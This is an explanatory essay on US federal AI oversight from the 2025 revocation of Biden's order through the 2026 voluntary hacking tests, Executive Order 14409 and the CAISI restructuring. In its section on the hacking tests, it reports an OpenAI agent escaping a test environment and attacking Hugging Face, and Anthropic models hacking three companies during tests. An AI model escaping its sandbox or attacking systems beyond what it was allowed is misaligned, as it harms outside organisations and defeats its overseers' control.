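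These steps fit what Biden had encouraged, but the FTC would probably have done much of this without the order. The commission had asked for public comments on the cloud business in March 2023, seven months before the order, and it published what it had learned 17 days after Biden signed it. Its chair, Lina Khan, had been warning since that spring that existing law applied to AI.

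## From revocation in 2025 to government tests of AI models in 2026

Trump revoked the Biden order on the day he took office without saying what would replace it. Davalos and Seddiq wrote that this immediately halted its main safety and transparency requirements for developers. That was true of the duty to report training plans and safety tests, which depended on the order. Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but never finalized it, so developers had no separate rule to follow.

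NIST's published guidance stayed available, and the AI Safety Institute kept its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 January, Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. Davalos and Seddiq expected him to take a more hands-off approach while continuing Biden's emphasis on competition with China, and he did so for more than a year.

On 21 January Bloomberg Law reported, in a story with no public byline, that the revocation left the institute's future in doubt. The institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, some recruited from Stanford and MIT.

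Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards had been voluntary, so they had not legally bound anyone. The center kept evaluating commercial AI systems for security, as Lutnick had said it would.

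### What the AI Action Plan asked of agencies

The AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, and that it check foreign rivals' systems for backdoors and other weaknesses. The center would also study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

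Commerce's other tasks mostly concerned trade. Under the plan, the department would help US companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software to allies. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, possibly with features that reveal a chip's location.

Biden had encouraged the FTC to protect consumers from AI. Trump's plan recommended reviewing investigations the commission began under Biden to make sure they did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also recommended that the commission review its final orders and try to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service and one of the five targets of Operation AI Comply.

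Rozen has no known report on either the revocation or the plan. Her 2025 reporting came closest to AI policy in November, when she reported that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized body, eight months before its charter was due to end. Her source was Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which had taken over many of DOGE's functions. She also reported that efforts to cut regulations and to use AI to review federal rules were continuing without DOGE.

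### Early access for Commerce's testers

Rozen returned to AI policy in the spring of 2026, when concern about hacking was pushing the administration toward more oversight. In April, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. On 5 May, CAISI announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to give it early access to new models. In a report reprinted by Insurance Journal as *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), Rozen and Aditya Soni connected the agreements to officials' alarm over Mythos.

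Alarm over Mythos may have hastened the agreements, but it can't fully explain them. Rozen and Soni noted that the agreements fulfilled a pledge from July 2025, when the AI Action Plan called for such tests. They also built on the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), those two companies had since renegotiated their terms to fit the plan.

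CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Microsoft promised to develop shared datasets and testing procedures with government scientists and had signed a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. The US agreements also covered research and assessments after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

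The details of the agreements later disappeared from Commerce's website. Neither the department nor the White House responded when Reuters asked why. CAISI had also recently changed directors. Chris Fall replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days.

### The order Trump postponed and the order he signed

On 21 May, Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw (2026) reported in *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount* that Trump was expected to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity as soon as that day. Unnamed sources told them the order would ask developers, on a voluntary basis, to give the government their models 90 days before release and to give early access to providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks.

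The reporters described this as a possible middle ground between two groups of Trump's supporters. Populists including Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Amy Kremer, a political organizer, wanted mandatory security tests and government approval of potentially dangerous systems. Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's lead AI official in March, were on the other side. In the story, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit often aligned with the tech industry, objected that holding models back for vetting would not keep the technology from US enemies for long, though it might give the country a short-term advantage.

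Other newsrooms described the draft similarly. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday* (2026) reported that it would not make approval mandatory and would bring AI companies into existing programs for sharing information about cyber threats. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, wrote that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, would have 60 days to develop the framework. Her sources said the draft put off deciding what to do if vetting showed a model was dangerous.

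Trump postponed the ceremony that day, saying he worried the order would weaken American companies' lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version now known as Executive Order 14409.

The largest known change was to the review period. The shelved draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and the signed order allowed up to 30. Freifeld and colleagues were right about the draft's 90 days and about voluntary participation, which the final text kept. They were wrong about the timing, though they had written only that Trump was "expected" to sign. AM 920 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, an Associated Press story, reported that it was not immediately clear how much the two versions differed.

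Section 3 of the signed order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can carry out cyber operations, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The government would use the results to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". The departments involved include Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce.

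Biden's approach instead relied mainly on the amount of computation used in training. Developers could work out in advance whether a model would exceed his public limit, but the limit was only a rough guide to danger. Testing a model's hacking ability measures the danger more directly. But if the scoring is secret, developers may not know what the threshold is, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally to every company.

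Ten days after the signing, the administration used a much stronger power when Commerce imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, called the month's events an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight" of advanced AI. OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

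At the same time, the administration was trying to stop states from writing their own AI rules. On 5 June Rozen and David Shepardson reported that two House members, one from each party, had released a draft bill that would bar states from regulating AI development. The Senate had already overwhelmingly rejected the idea.

### The hacking tests and the meeting in August

In July, OpenAI reported that one of its agents (AI systems that can act on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic said some of its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests in which it had mistakenly given them internet access.

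On 3 August, Rozen (2026) reported in *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* that the administration had finished designing its voluntary hacking tests, citing a White House official. Meta and Anthropic had been invited to discuss the tests the next day, and The Information reported that OpenAI and Google had been too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to talk about the tests and his company's upcoming models.

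Rozen followed OpenAI in describing the break-in at Hugging Face as the work of one agent. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The incident was therefore much larger than it had appeared when the White House called the meeting.

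The tests were also less complete than "finalized" suggests. The official did not immediately tell Rozen how officials would report results, what metrics they would use or whether the public would see any of it. According to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, the administration was still working out the metrics, disclosure and starting date with the companies. The same article gives the best argument for the program, that a voluntary scheme operating now is better than a mandatory one that arrives years late. That is persuasive if the tests are running, which outsiders could not confirm.

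On the day of the meeting, five Senate Democrats complained about the secrecy. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) said basic questions remained about how the June order would work and called the administration's responses to recent Anthropic and OpenAI models "haphazard".

### The dispute over industry ties

Two days later, Rozen and Alper (2026) reported in *Trump’s tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans and Democrats* that critics from both parties blamed the president's ties to the tech industry for his limited response to the hacks. Bannon told Reuters the relationship between companies and government staff was "too cozy" and called for at least a basic regulatory system. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said Trump had been "AWOL" because he thought the billionaire owners of AI companies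 were on his side. Representative Gregorio Casar, a Texas Democrat, mocked a "'voluntary' review that no one has seen".

Rozen and Alper supported the story with campaign finance records. Tech companies and executives had given over $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign efforts and to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with him. Most of that probably came from Elon Musk, who spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and its founders gave $12 million after Trump's second inauguration.

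The White House did not respond to requests for comment. It had earlier said it was monitoring the Hugging Face incident, and Trump had said he was looking at controls on AI. The closest thing to a defense in the article is Sacks's long-standing argument that regulation would slow American companies in their race with Chinese competitors. Sacks, by then only an outside adviser, also did not respond to Reuters.

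These records show that the companies had access and a reason to seek favorable treatment, but they don't show that donations changed a decision. Some evidence suggests that they didn't. The government asked OpenAI to limit a release in the same summer, despite Brockman's donation. Industry advocates also told Freifeld and colleagues that they wanted CAISI to play a leading role, so at least part of the industry wanted voluntary government testing. The critics have a stronger case on mandatory rules, which the industry's allies in the administration opposed and Trump had not adopted.

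The agreement between the parties was also narrower than the headline implies. The story quotes two Democratic members of Congress and two conservative activists, but no elected Republican. Some Republicans in Congress wanted more action, though. In July, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas had joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in proposing an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when an advanced system was at risk of escaping control.

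### The tests at the end of 2026

The government still had not published the testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration then agreed to settle a public records lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. Despite that agreement, the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

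Responsibility for the tests has been moving away from Commerce. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, took a key role. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were participating. The NSA wanted access to "all" models, whereas Rozen and Alper had described a program in which only a few would be tested.

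CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is in charge of voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, which leaves the classified benchmarking in the June order largely to others.

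In October, the White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had made the change necessary.

By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics feared that officials would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but without published results, outsiders would struggle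 to detect interference.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks. On 29 September, he had also announced an accord with AI companies under which they would carry out "tremendous self-policing", with internal and external reviews. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies follow the accord.

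As of December 2026, the tests are formally voluntary. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and no known rule makes a company submit a model. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The export controls on Anthropic are the strongest support for that description, because they showed that Commerce could take a model off the market without any testing law.

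The comparison with licensing is useful but imperfect, because a licensing system normally has published criteria and a formal decision that a company can challenge, and this program has neither. A developer whose models have little hacking ability can probably ignore the program, but for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, refusing a request would risk a fight with a government that has already forced one company to withdraw its best models.

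The administration also affected testing abroad by asking developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration reversed this position in October, allowing American companies to share their models with Britain again without coming into conflict with the White House.
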